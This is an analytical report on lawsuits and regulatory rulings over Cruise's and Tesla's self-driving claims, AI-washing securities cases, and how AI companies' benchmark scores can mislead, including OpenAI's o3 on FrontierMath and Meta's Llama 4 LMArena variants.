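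The financial penalties were small. In its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) accused Cruise of withholding a full account of the crash for 15 days. Cruise offered to pay $75,000, and the judge asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each day instead. The commission approved a settlement for that total, $112,500, on June 20, 2024 (Chiem, 2024, *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*). SFist (2024) reported that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise had paid the injured woman $8 million.

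Chapman (2024) reported in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* that NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty against Cruise on September 30. The consent order also required Cruise to report for two years on its mileage by postcode, software updates and known traffic violations.

In November 2024 Cruise settled a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of supervision, during which prosecutors could revive the case if Cruise broke the terms, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Cruise accepted responsibility for the charge, which is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding on intent. But the settlement does not show what a trial would have established or which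 employees meant to deceive.

The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. Losing the permit cost Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its main business in San Francisco. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it announced, on December 10, 2024, that it would stop funding robotaxis and move the technical work into driver assistance for its own cars. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash may not have been the only cause. By then, GM's shareholders had sued over what the company had told them about Cruise's technology.

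## Investor lawsuits over self-driving claims

Shareholders of both GM and Tesla sued over executives' statements about self-driving technology, and US judges dismissed most of their claims without hearing evidence. At that stage, the judge assumes the shareholders' allegations are correct and asks whether they describe fraud in enough detail, which is hard to do without seeing the company's records. A dismissal therefore doesn't establish that the statements were true. The challenges to statements about safety failed in both cases, but in the GM case, complaints about a technical label and about Cruise's account of the October 2023 crash survived. California's motor-vehicle regulator, which applies a different test, found Tesla's marketing misleading two weeks after an appeals court ruled against Tesla's shareholders.

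### What a shareholder must show

Most of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares. It also bans leaving out a material fact when the omission makes the company's statements misleading.

Federal judge Shalina Kumar wrote in her March 2025 opinion in *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (FindLaw) that a shareholder must show a false or misleading statement of material fact, scienter, a connection with trading in the shares, reliance on the statement, a financial loss, and that the statement caused the loss. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of information. Scienter means intent to deceive or recklessness well beyond ordinary carelessness.

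The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for shareholders to sue for fraud. They must identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and give facts that make fraud at least as convincing an explanation as an innocent one. The act also usually stops them from demanding internal documents until the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss, so they have to build their complaint from former employees' accounts, press reports and regulators' findings.

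Reliance is easier to show because the price of a heavily traded share tends to reflect public statements. Courts therefore generally presume that people who bought at that price relied on those statements, even if they never read them.

Companies can defend a statement as puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, such as "world-class technology". The Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision also protects opinions unless the speaker did not believe them, they contained a false fact, or they left out facts about their basis that a reasonable investor would expect. The safe harbour protects forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings or if shareholders cannot prove the speaker knew they were false. It doesn't cover statements about the present, such as a current crash rate. It also doesn't cover statements made in an initial share offering, where a separate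 law governs the prospectus.

Companies also have only a narrow duty to volunteer bad news. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), shareholders sued an infrastructure company for not warning them about a coming UN limit on sulphur in ship fuel, which threatened its fuel-storage business. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an omission violates the rule's ban on misleading statements only if it turns something the company said into a half-truth. This holds even if another SEC rule required the company to disclose the information. Investors would therefore struggle to challenge a chart of miles driven just because it omits crashes, but they would have a much stronger case against a company that announced "zero incidents" when there had been three.

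### "Fully driverless" and "Level 4"

The GM case covers people who bought GM shares between February 2021 and November 2023. They said Cruise was worth about $30 billion, more than half of GM's market value, so news about its software could move GM's share price. They also said the shares fell by about 2.3%, 4.8% and 3% as the truth came out in stages after the crash.

GM and Cruise executives called the cars "fully driverless", "fully autonomous" and "truly driverless". The shareholders took this to mean that the cars could drive safely, reliably and legally without human help. They alleged that Cruise had 1.5 workers for each vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles.

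Judge Kumar dismissed this claim, concluding that, given how the companies had used the phrase, a reasonable investor would have understood "fully driverless" to mean that nobody sat behind the wheel, which was true. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had said on an October 2021 earnings call that the service would "take the driver out of the vehicle", and a Cruise blog post defined its fully autonomous miles as miles "without a safety driver". Cruise and the press had also disclosed the remote staff, and California's rules for driverless cars anticipated them.

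This reasoning is weakest on the same blog post, in which Cruise wrote that a fully driverless car must be able to drive "fully autonomously 100% of the time". Kumar read this as a contrast with driver-assistance systems, which need someone ready to take over. That reading is fair, but some investors could have taken "100% of the time" literally, and judges are supposed to give shareholders the benefit of the doubt at this stage.

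"Level 4" comes from a scale of driving automation published by the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). A Level 4 system must do all the real-time driving within the conditions it is designed for. If it can't continue safely, it must bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

The shareholders gave two reasons why Cruise's cars fell short of the standard. First, the cars often stalled in traffic, blocked emergency vehicles and needed employees to fetch them, which suggested that they had not stopped properly. Second, remote staff directed the cars 2 to 4% of the time, with instructions such as to reverse or make U-turns. Cruise and GM replied that stopping in the road was what the standard required. Kumar noted that the standard allows this in some situations but calls for a longer manoeuvre in others, so she left the question for later in the case.

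The shareholders could still lose on this point. SAE distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, in which a person advises the car but the software keeps driving. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, described the 2 to 4% as assistance. If the evidence supports him, the figure doesn't rule out Level 4.

### Why the safety comparison failed

Barra had also said that Cruise's cars were already safer than a human driver. The shareholders responded with many examples of erratic driving. They also calculated that if every car in the US hit children at Cruise's rate, it would happen more than 27 times a day.

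Kumar dismissed the claim because the complaint had no figure for human drivers, who might hit just as many children or drive just as erratically. Without such a figure, neither a company nor its shareholders can show whether its cars are safer than human drivers. The shareholders could probably have found at least a rough one, since federal agencies publish estimates of how many children drivers hit. But the company has a large advantage in this kind of dispute, because it can announce that its cars are safer without publishing the comparison that anyone who sues has to supply.

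The court also seems to have made a mistake because it lacked a proper denominator. When Cruise announced its recall, it estimated that a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The shareholders converted this to 82 to 820 collisions a day, and Kumar inferred that the cars would "frequently" have failed to stop safely. But the conversion assumes about 8.2 billion miles of driving a day, roughly the total for the whole country. Cruise's cars had driven little more than five million miles in total, and at the estimated rate, that distance would produce at most about half a collision. The Level 4 claim had other support, so the mistake may not have changed the result.

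### What the executives knew

Shareholders also had to show scienter separately for each person. Barra chaired Cruise's board, received quarterly reports on the technology and spoke weekly with Dan Ammann, Cruise's chief executive until December 2021. Kumar held that this did not show she knew about the bad stops or the amount of remote driving. GM's chief financial officer had told investors "We're full Level 4", but the shareholders couldn't show that he had seen evidence against it.

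The investors offered much more to support their claims against Vogt and Cruise's chief operating officer, Gil West. Former employees described a database of safety risks, another of employees' concerns, and monthly reports on how often remote staff intervened. They said Vogt got a call about broken-down cars "almost every night". Kumar concluded that, if the allegations were true, both men had at least recklessly disregarded the facts, and she attributed their state of mind to Cruise.

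The claim over a statement by Ammann failed to meet this requirement. In October 2021, he told investors that Cruise had a system that could operate "without a human in the loop". Kumar found that a reasonable investor could take this to mean no human input at all, and the defendants did not argue that it was true in that sense. She dismissed the claim anyway, because the shareholders had not connected Ammann with any report on remote operators.

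The statements about the crash were simpler to judge. Nobody disputed in court that Cruise had misled reporters by leaving out the dragging, and Vogt had insisted on approving every media statement. The claim that the car had come to a complete stop was a clear half-truth, because the car did stop but then moved again. Cruise argued that the statements were unrelated to GM shares, but Kumar found it enough that analysts valuing GM would have considered them.

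| Statement | Did shareholders adequately allege that it was misleading? | Did they adequately allege scienter? | Defendants left after February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fully driverless" and similar phrases | No | Not considered | None |
| "Without a human in the loop" | Yes | No | None |
| "Level 4", and related statements about permits | Yes | For Vogt, West and Cruise only | Cruise, Vogt, West |
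| "Safer than a human driver" | No | Not considered | None |
| Technology ready to earn revenue | Defendants challenged this too late | Defendants challenged this too late | Cruise, Vogt, West, Ammann |
| Account of the crash given to the press | Yes | For Vogt and Cruise | Cruise, Vogt |

### GM's dismissal and the remaining claims

GM was dismissed from the case on February 11, 2026, because neither it nor its executives had made the statements still at issue against it. The dismissal did not depend on whether those statements were accurate. They presented Cruise's technology as ready for business, and included Vogt's 2022 remark that there was "basically zero incremental work to get to revenue". The shareholders had conceded at a hearing that they were suing each defendant only over that defendant's own words. Kumar agreed with GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss that she should therefore have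 dismissed the claims, according to the firm's own account, *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026).

That left GM shareholders suing Cruise, a company whose shares they had not bought. In late May they asked Kumar to let them proceed as a class, arguing that the case depended on public statements common to all of them, according to the timeline in Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al*. Cruise replied that the lead plaintiffs had no standing to bring the case, as Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit* reported. No decision on the class has been reported. Without a class, most shareholders would have too little at stake to sue alone, so the ruling could decide whether Cruise has to defend its use of "Level 4" at trial.

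### The Tesla appeal

On December 2, 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a shareholder suit over what Tesla and Musk had said about self-driving from 2019 to 2023. The three judges in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* ruled against the shareholders on every point. Their six-page decision does not bind later courts.

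The shareholders argued that Musk had wrongly presented the technology as safer than human drivers. The judges replied that he had claimed a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it, not that the technology could drive itself more safely than a person. Tesla told customers that the system needed "a fully attentive driver". Lists of faults and figures on how often drivers intervened did not show Musk's claim to be false.

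Traffic-safety researchers draw the same distinction when they criticise Tesla's crash statistics. The distinction helped Tesla in court because the narrower claim is harder to disprove.

Musk had said that the system was "capable of zero intervention drives". The judges similarly held that this did not mean it had reached full autonomy, and noted that Musk had said he still had to intervene himself. A system can complete some trips without help and need help on many others, so his statement was compatible with a high rate of intervention.

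The third group of statements concerned when full autonomy would arrive. At least four of the eight were opinions, and the shareholders had not shown that Musk disbelieved them. They cited Tesla's letters to the California DMV in late 2020 and March 2021, which described the technology more cautiously. The judges said these letters could not show that earlier statements were false. Tesla had also told the DMV only that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", not that the timeline was impossible.

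The shareholders also failed to establish scienter. Tesla had repeatedly warned that the technology was complex and might take longer than planned. Musk had said he was deeply involved in the engineering, but the shareholders could not identify anything he had learned that contradicted his statements. The Cruise shareholders had named specific reports and databases, and Kumar relied on that difference to distinguish her case from the lower court's ruling for Tesla.

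Musk's share sales were the most disputed evidence of motive. *Musk Lied About Tesla To Fund Twitter Buy, 9th Circ. Told* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that the shareholders told the appeals court he needed a high share price to buy Twitter. The judges saw the purchase as an innocent reason for selling, and noted that he sold after the alleged truth had come out. His need for cash explains why he sold, but it would also have given him a reason to want a high price. The timing is a better answer to the shareholders, because someone profiting from a deception would normally sell before it ends.

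The Ninth Circuit denied a rehearing, according to a January report from Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026). The court had not needed to decide whether the safe harbour applied, or whether Tesla had lost that protection through an earlier settlement with the SEC.

The ruling also did not examine Tesla executives' 2025 claims to investors that FSD is seven or ten times safer. Those claims are easier to test than Musk's earlier remarks because they contain a number, and shareholders can cite the researchers who recalculated the tenfold figure as roughly threefold. Shareholders would still need evidence that the executives knew the comparison was flawed and that correcting it had hurt the share price.

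### The same product names under California law

On December 16, 2025, the California DMV ruled that Tesla had broken state law by marketing its driver assistance as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The agency's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) also cites Tesla's website, which said the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Cars with these features could not drive themselves when Tesla published the claim, and the DMV said they still couldn't.

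Tesla argued that the DMV's false-advertising case violated its right to free speech, and that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 without objecting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge rejected Tesla's defence. The judge wrote that the name Autopilot followed an unlawful tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

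The judge proposed suspending Tesla's California licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings but permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold, and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would take effect. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. In February it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided any suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

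Tesla is still contesting the California DMV's false advertising ruling. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reported that Tesla's complaint, dated February 13, 2026, said the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. The case is in the state's Superior Court, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, and no outcome has been reported.

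The DMV ruling and the investor decision are compatible, even though "no action required" and "zero intervention drives" sound alike. The appeals court considered what investors would conclude from everything Tesla had told them, including its warnings and Musk's remarks about intervening. The DMV considered what the marketing suggested to car buyers, and it did not have to show that Tesla had committed fraud or that anyone had lost money.

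Customers have brought their own case, which centres on Tesla's October 2016 statement that all of its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Tesla has changed the hardware several times since, and Musk acknowledged in 2024 that customers might need an upgrade, according to *Court Certifies Damages and Injunctive Relief Classes Against Tesla* by the plaintiffs' lawyers at CPM Legal. The customers are suing under three California consumer laws and for fraud, negligent misrepresentation and negligence, according to FindLaw's *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*.

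In August 2025 federal judge Rita Lin allowed thousands of California buyers to sue Tesla together. The legal blog post *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) noted that Tesla doesn't pay for traditional advertising and reaches customers mainly through its website, events and Musk's social-media account. Lin inferred that buyers had probably seen the hardware claim on the website. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief supporting Tesla, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Losavio v. Tesla Inc. Ninth Circuit* (2026), objected that a buyer could have ordered the software in a showroom without visiting the page that made the claim.

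The Ninth Circuit agreed with Tesla and threw out Lin's order on October 16, 2026. *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the court found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. The court did not decide whether the hardware claim was false, and the case continues without a class for now.

Courts usually presume that shareholders relied on a public statement, but require them to prove the speaker's state of mind. Customers do not have to prove intent for most of their claims, but to sue as a group they have to show that everyone in the group saw the statement.

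| Who challenged Tesla | Do they have to prove intent or recklessness? | Do they have to prove that people relied on the claim? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, under Rule 10b-5 | Yes | Courts usually presume it | Dismissed |
| California DMV | No | No | Marketing found misleading, Tesla has sued |
| Customers, mainly under state consumer law | For fraud, but not for most other claims | Yes, and a class needs evidence that covers every member | No class for now, case continues |

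### Other AI cases

Suits over AI claims have become common. The consultancy Charles River Associates counted 87 securities class actions with AI-related allegations from 2021 to March 2026 (*AI-related securities litigation*, 2026). Annual filings rose from nine in 2023 to 23 in 2024 and 21 in 2025, or from 4% of all securities class actions to about 10%. Other counts are lower because they use narrower definitions of an AI case. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026) counted 15 in 2024 in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*.

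Few of these suits seem to be about safety. Of the 87 suits in CRA's sample, 67 involved claims about sales, demand or the performance of AI products, and 37 involved AI washing, in which a company overstates what its AI does. Safety problems would most likely appear among the 25 suits that concerned limits or failures of the technology. Many suits fall into more than one group.

The early rulings mostly favoured companies. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) reviewed nine decisions on motions to dismiss in cases filed between January 2023 and June 2025. Judges granted all nine motions at least in part, and the cases were no more likely to survive than other securities suits. But some of the nine cases continued. Cruise is still defending the GM case more than a year later. In another, the judge let a claim proceed against the online marketplace GigaCloud,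 which had advertised "complex AI software" but, according to former employees, relied on manual calculations and 100 IT staff.

Judges appear to have kept to the same approach in 2026. Bongiorno, Lewis and colleagues found in *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules* that early decisions that year allowed suits to continue only where shareholders had identified a specific, checkable statement about the present and pointed to internal facts that contradicted it.

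The SEC has more power than shareholders, since it can demand documents and does not have to prove reliance or loss. Under some of its rules, it only has to prove negligence. It has used this power mainly against companies whose AI was missing or did less than they claimed. In March 2024 it settled its first AI-washing cases, against the investment advisers Delphia, which paid $225,000, and Global Predictions, which paid $175,000. Delphia had falsely told clients that it fed their personal data into machine-learning models to choose investments.

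In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but the SEC found that people had to help with the vast majority of orders. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that contract workers abroad were completing purchases that Nate said its AI handled.

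These cases are relatively easy because an investigator can establish whether a person or a program did the work. Evaluating a claim that a real system is seven times safer than a human driver means arguing over crash definitions, road types and comparison groups. The SEC did not have to judge a statistic of that kind in any of these cases.

### Do companies gain from vague wording?

Pao and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Cooley, argue that the GM ruling made technical language riskier than plain English. They say "fully driverless" and "Level 4" expressed essentially the same idea, but only the challenge to "Level 4" survived, because judges hesitate to dismiss claims they lack the expertise to assess. They expect companies to turn to broader, less precise descriptions, which they call "unfortunate but foreseeable".

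A published standard gives shareholders something definite to compare with the facts. Hedged language, in turn, helps companies defend against these suits. In August 2025 a judge dismissed a suit against the software company GitLab over its AI claims, partly because its executives had kept saying "we believe" and "we feel". The former employees in that case also did not name any feature that had underperformed.

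But the GM opinion doesn't support a simple contrast between vague and precise language. Kumar gave "fully driverless" a definite meaning rather than dismissing it as puffery. She worked through the SAE definitions in detail, found that the companies had explained that meaning, and concluded that the term was accurate. She held that "without a human in the loop", which is plain English, could have misled investors. The account of the crash was also in plain English.

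More often, the companies were protected because outsiders could not get the facts. Data could confirm or refute the claim "safer than a human driver", but it failed as a basis for suit because the shareholders had no comparison with human drivers. The Level 4 claim survived because former employees came forward and Vogt had disclosed how often remote staff helped. A company that wants to avoid such suits therefore has at least as much reason to keep its crash records private as to be vague. *Macquarie* strengthens the reason for secrecy, because a company that publishes some of its safety data risks telling a half-truth, while one that publishes none usually takes no risk under Rule 10b-5.

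### The case for strict limits

There are good reasons to make these suits difficult. Share prices fall for many reasons, and lawyers can nearly always find an optimistic statement from before the fall. CRA found that the typical company in its sample had lost 58% of its peak market value by the end of the period covered by the suit, but cautioned that market and industry conditions contributed to such losses. If every missed forecast led to a trial, executives would stop making forecasts, and investors would learn less. Shareholders also bear much of the cost when their company pays a settlement.

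The Chamber of Commerce makes similar arguments against customers' suits. It says that classes full of people who never saw a claim force companies to pay for harm that did not happen, and that customers eventually cover the cost through higher prices. Bongiorno and colleagues, whose firm, WilmerHale, also represents companies, say the 1995 act is working as intended as a gatekeeper.

The defence is most convincing for forecasts. Musk's predictions about full autonomy were wrong for years, but anyone could tell they were predictions and see when the predicted dates passed. The defence is weaker for statistics about present safety, because the company already has the records and shareholders normally can't see them until their lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss. Loosening the rules for these lawsuits would be an indirect remedy, since the suits would still depend on a fall in the share price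 and would mainly compensate investors rather than people hurt in crashes. Regulators could act more directly by requiring companies to report mileage and crashes in a standard form, or by banning false safety statements, as California's AI safety statute does for some claims about catastrophic risk.

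## Benchmark scores in AI model launches

When AI companies launch a model, they publish its scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A score is far more specific than a claim like "safer than a human driver", and outsiders can often repeat the test. But most benchmarks measure capability, and a model that solves more problems is not necessarily less likely to cause harm. Scores can mislead even about capability, because they depend heavily on how the company runs the test. Both OpenAI and Meta have announced scores that their released models could not match.

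### How a company produces a score

A company first chooses the tasks, and one benchmark can contain sets of very different difficulty. Digital Applied (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 46.3% on the main set of FrontierCode, a test of software repairs, but 29.3% on a harder subset.

The company also chooses which version of the model to test. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos has lighter safeguards and is open only to vetted organisations. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

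The safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 could hand a task to a weaker model. A chart in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* shows this happening on every task in one test. Testers who switch the safeguards off measure a model the public can't use. The same article points out that a result measured with the safeguards on can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them.

Results also depend on the tools a model can use and its effort setting, which controls how much computation it spends on a task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports 30% fewer responses with errors than the previous model gave, but OpenAI measured this with a search tool on and effort at its maximum. On FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 45.3% at "High" effort, at an average cost of $6.72 a task, and 49.1% at the next setting up. At maximum effort, the average cost rose to $44.70 a task and the score fell slightly.

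The number of attempts can change a score more than any of these. FrontierCode averages five attempts at each task. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving any task, and its attempts are independent. Its average over five attempts will be about 30%. If the company instead counts a task as solved when any of the five succeeds, the expected score is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

FrontierCode marks answers using hidden software tests and a written list of criteria. Mathematical proofs are harder to mark automatically, so companies often use other AI models to mark them. *Section 6*, an outside summary of an Anthropic model card, describes how three models marked Claude Mythos Preview's answers to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two were Anthropic's own, which could have made the marking too generous. But Anthropic used the lowest of the three marks, and the outside judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro,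 agreed on 58 of 60 solutions. The score of 97.6% therefore seems reasonably secure.

Small differences between models may also be due to chance. On a test of scientific research, Vellum lists 52.6% for Fable 5.1, 29.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5, 24.7% for Fable 5 and 22.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each with a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points. The gap between two such scores has a standard error of 5 to 6.4 points. Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 is about four times that, so it is almost certainly real. The order of the other three could easily change if Anthropic repeated the test.

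### The Claude Fable 5.2 launch

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, included a table of scores. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reported the results in the first six rows below. The last row is an outside test for comparison.

| Test | Task | Fable 5.2 | Comparison | Who ran the Fable 5.2 test |
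|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes good enough to merge | 49.1% | GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% | Anthropic |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Software engineering | 69.9% | GPT-6 Astra 65.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2% | Anthropic |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9% | Anthropic |
| AA-Briefcase, head-to-head rating | Office and knowledge work | 1,785 | Claude Opus 5.5 1,800 | Anthropic |
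| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.1 17.9% | Anthropic |
| Simulated robotics | Controlling a robot | 64.9% | Claude Fable 5.1 27.6% | Anthropic |
| Intelligence Index | A combined score from several tests | 65 | Gemini 4 Carbon 59 | Artificial Analysis |

Vonk writes that Anthropic made all the measurements in its table, but it may not have measured every rival's score. Franzen notes that the companies used different tasks for one cybersecurity test, which suggests that the figure for OpenAI's model came from OpenAI.

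One of the two new Claude models leads on 13 of the table's 15 rows, but not every lead comes from a fair comparison. Seven rows have no score for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon, so they can't show whether Claude is ahead of both. On FrontierCode, Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at "Medium", so some of the eight-point gap may reflect computing effort. Vonk also points out that Fable's listed cybersecurity and biology scores are really from Mythos, which most customers can't use.

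Fable's 15-point loss to Opus 5.5 on AA-Briefcase means little. On the usual scale for such ratings, a gap of that size means Opus would win about 52% of direct comparisons. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Opus stayed ahead only in a few places where a judge assesses the finished work.

The table's overall message is still right. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks the model first of 74 on an index it runs itself, although each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers, though Anthropic could review and edit the summary in which this appeared.

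### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The research group Epoch AI built it with money from OpenAI. When OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024, it reported a score of 25.2%, while no other model had passed 2%.

Epoch disclosed the funding only that day, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set hidden from the company. Epoch later admitted it should have been more open with its contributors. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, but outsiders had only a verbal agreement to rely on.

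OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch's test gave it about 10% on FrontierMath. Wiggers (2025), in TechCrunch's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied*, reported several possible reasons for the difference. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of problems, since an earlier edition of the benchmark had 180 problems and the one Epoch used had 290. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December 2024 chart had included a lower score, close to the one Epoch found.

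A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers, and 10% on 290 problems is 29. Chance can't explain the 15-point gap, which is about four times its standard error. The later set may have been harder, but OpenAI's account suggests that much of the difference came from the model and the amount of computing it used. The December score was probably an honest measurement of a system that customers never received.

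Later models soon passed the 25% reported for o3 on FrontierMath. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is here* reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 on the benchmark's first three tiers of difficulty, up from 31.0% for the model before it. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Todd (2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped*. As a forecast, the 25% was if anything too cautious, but it was more than double the score of the o3 that customers could buy.

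### Meta's Llama 4 and the private tests

On LMArena, a website also known as Chatbot Arena, visitors see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings, so a model's rating rises when people prefer its answers.

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which placed the model second. But Meta's announcement acknowledged in small print that the rated model was an "experimental chat version", which Meta had not released. The version that developers could download ranked 32nd once LMArena added it.

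Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of custom versions of its models and had optimised the one on LMArena for conversation (Robison, *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, 2025). A Meta executive also denied a rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It then published more than 2,000 of the contests for people to inspect and changed its rules.

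Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had done much more testing than the public knew. They found 27 private Meta variants on the site in the month before the launch, and another 16 on its separate image leaderboard. Google had ten private variants on the main site between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories. A company could disclose results selectively by testing many versions, publishing the best score and withdrawing the rest.

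The researchers also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly downloadable weights had received less than 30% combined. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gains on other kinds of task were small, so a company can improve its ranking by training on Arena data without making its model much better at anything else.

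Many of the authors work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. LMArena responded that the study contained factual errors, that any company was free to submit more models, and that a company does not treat its rivals unfairly by testing more often. It rejected the recommendation to publish scores for unreleased models, because the public could not check them, but agreed to change how it chooses which models to show.

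LMArena is right that private testing helps developers find out what users want. Its argument about unreleased models is weaker, because publishing the number of variants and their scores would let readers correct for selection even if nobody could try the rejected versions.

### The best of 27 equal variants

Private testing can raise a published score even if no variant is better than any other. Suppose a company tests *n* variants that all have the same true rating *μ*, and each measurement has a normally distributed random error with standard error *σ*. The chance that every measurement falls below *μ* + *zσ* is Φ(*z*)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *n* = 27, this chance reaches one half at *z* = 1.95. The average of the highest score is slightly larger:

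expected best score ≈ *μ* + 2.0*σ*

The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants scores, on average, about two standard errors above its true level. The gap is about 0.6 standard errors with two variants and 1.5 with ten.

An experiment in the same paper gives an estimate of the standard error. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% margins, one standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 ratings would be about 22 points too high. A model with a 22-point lead should win only 53% of contests. But models on the leaderboard are rated so closely that four others ranked between the two identical copies.

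The paper's larger estimates are less reliable. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in a simulation, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

The bias also shrinks if people keep voting on a model after the company has chosen it. If the final rating includes ten times as many votes as the private test did, an error of 22 points falls to about two. Using only new votes for the final rating would remove the bias.

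Selection of this kind probably explains little of Maverick's fall from second to 32nd. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, and the company had tuned one to please voters. A company can also legitimately choose the best of several different models if it then releases that model, though it still needs a fresh test to get an unbiased score.

### How investors use the scores

In June 2026 the financial-data company PitchBook published a note on Anthropic's planned share sale. The note, *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), rated Anthropic's business quality 8.2 out of 10, based on five weighted scores.

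| Dimension | Weight | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9.2 |
| Moat durability | 20% | 9.0 |
| Governance optionality | 20% | 8.0 |
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 6.5 |
| Compute independence | 15% | 8.0 |

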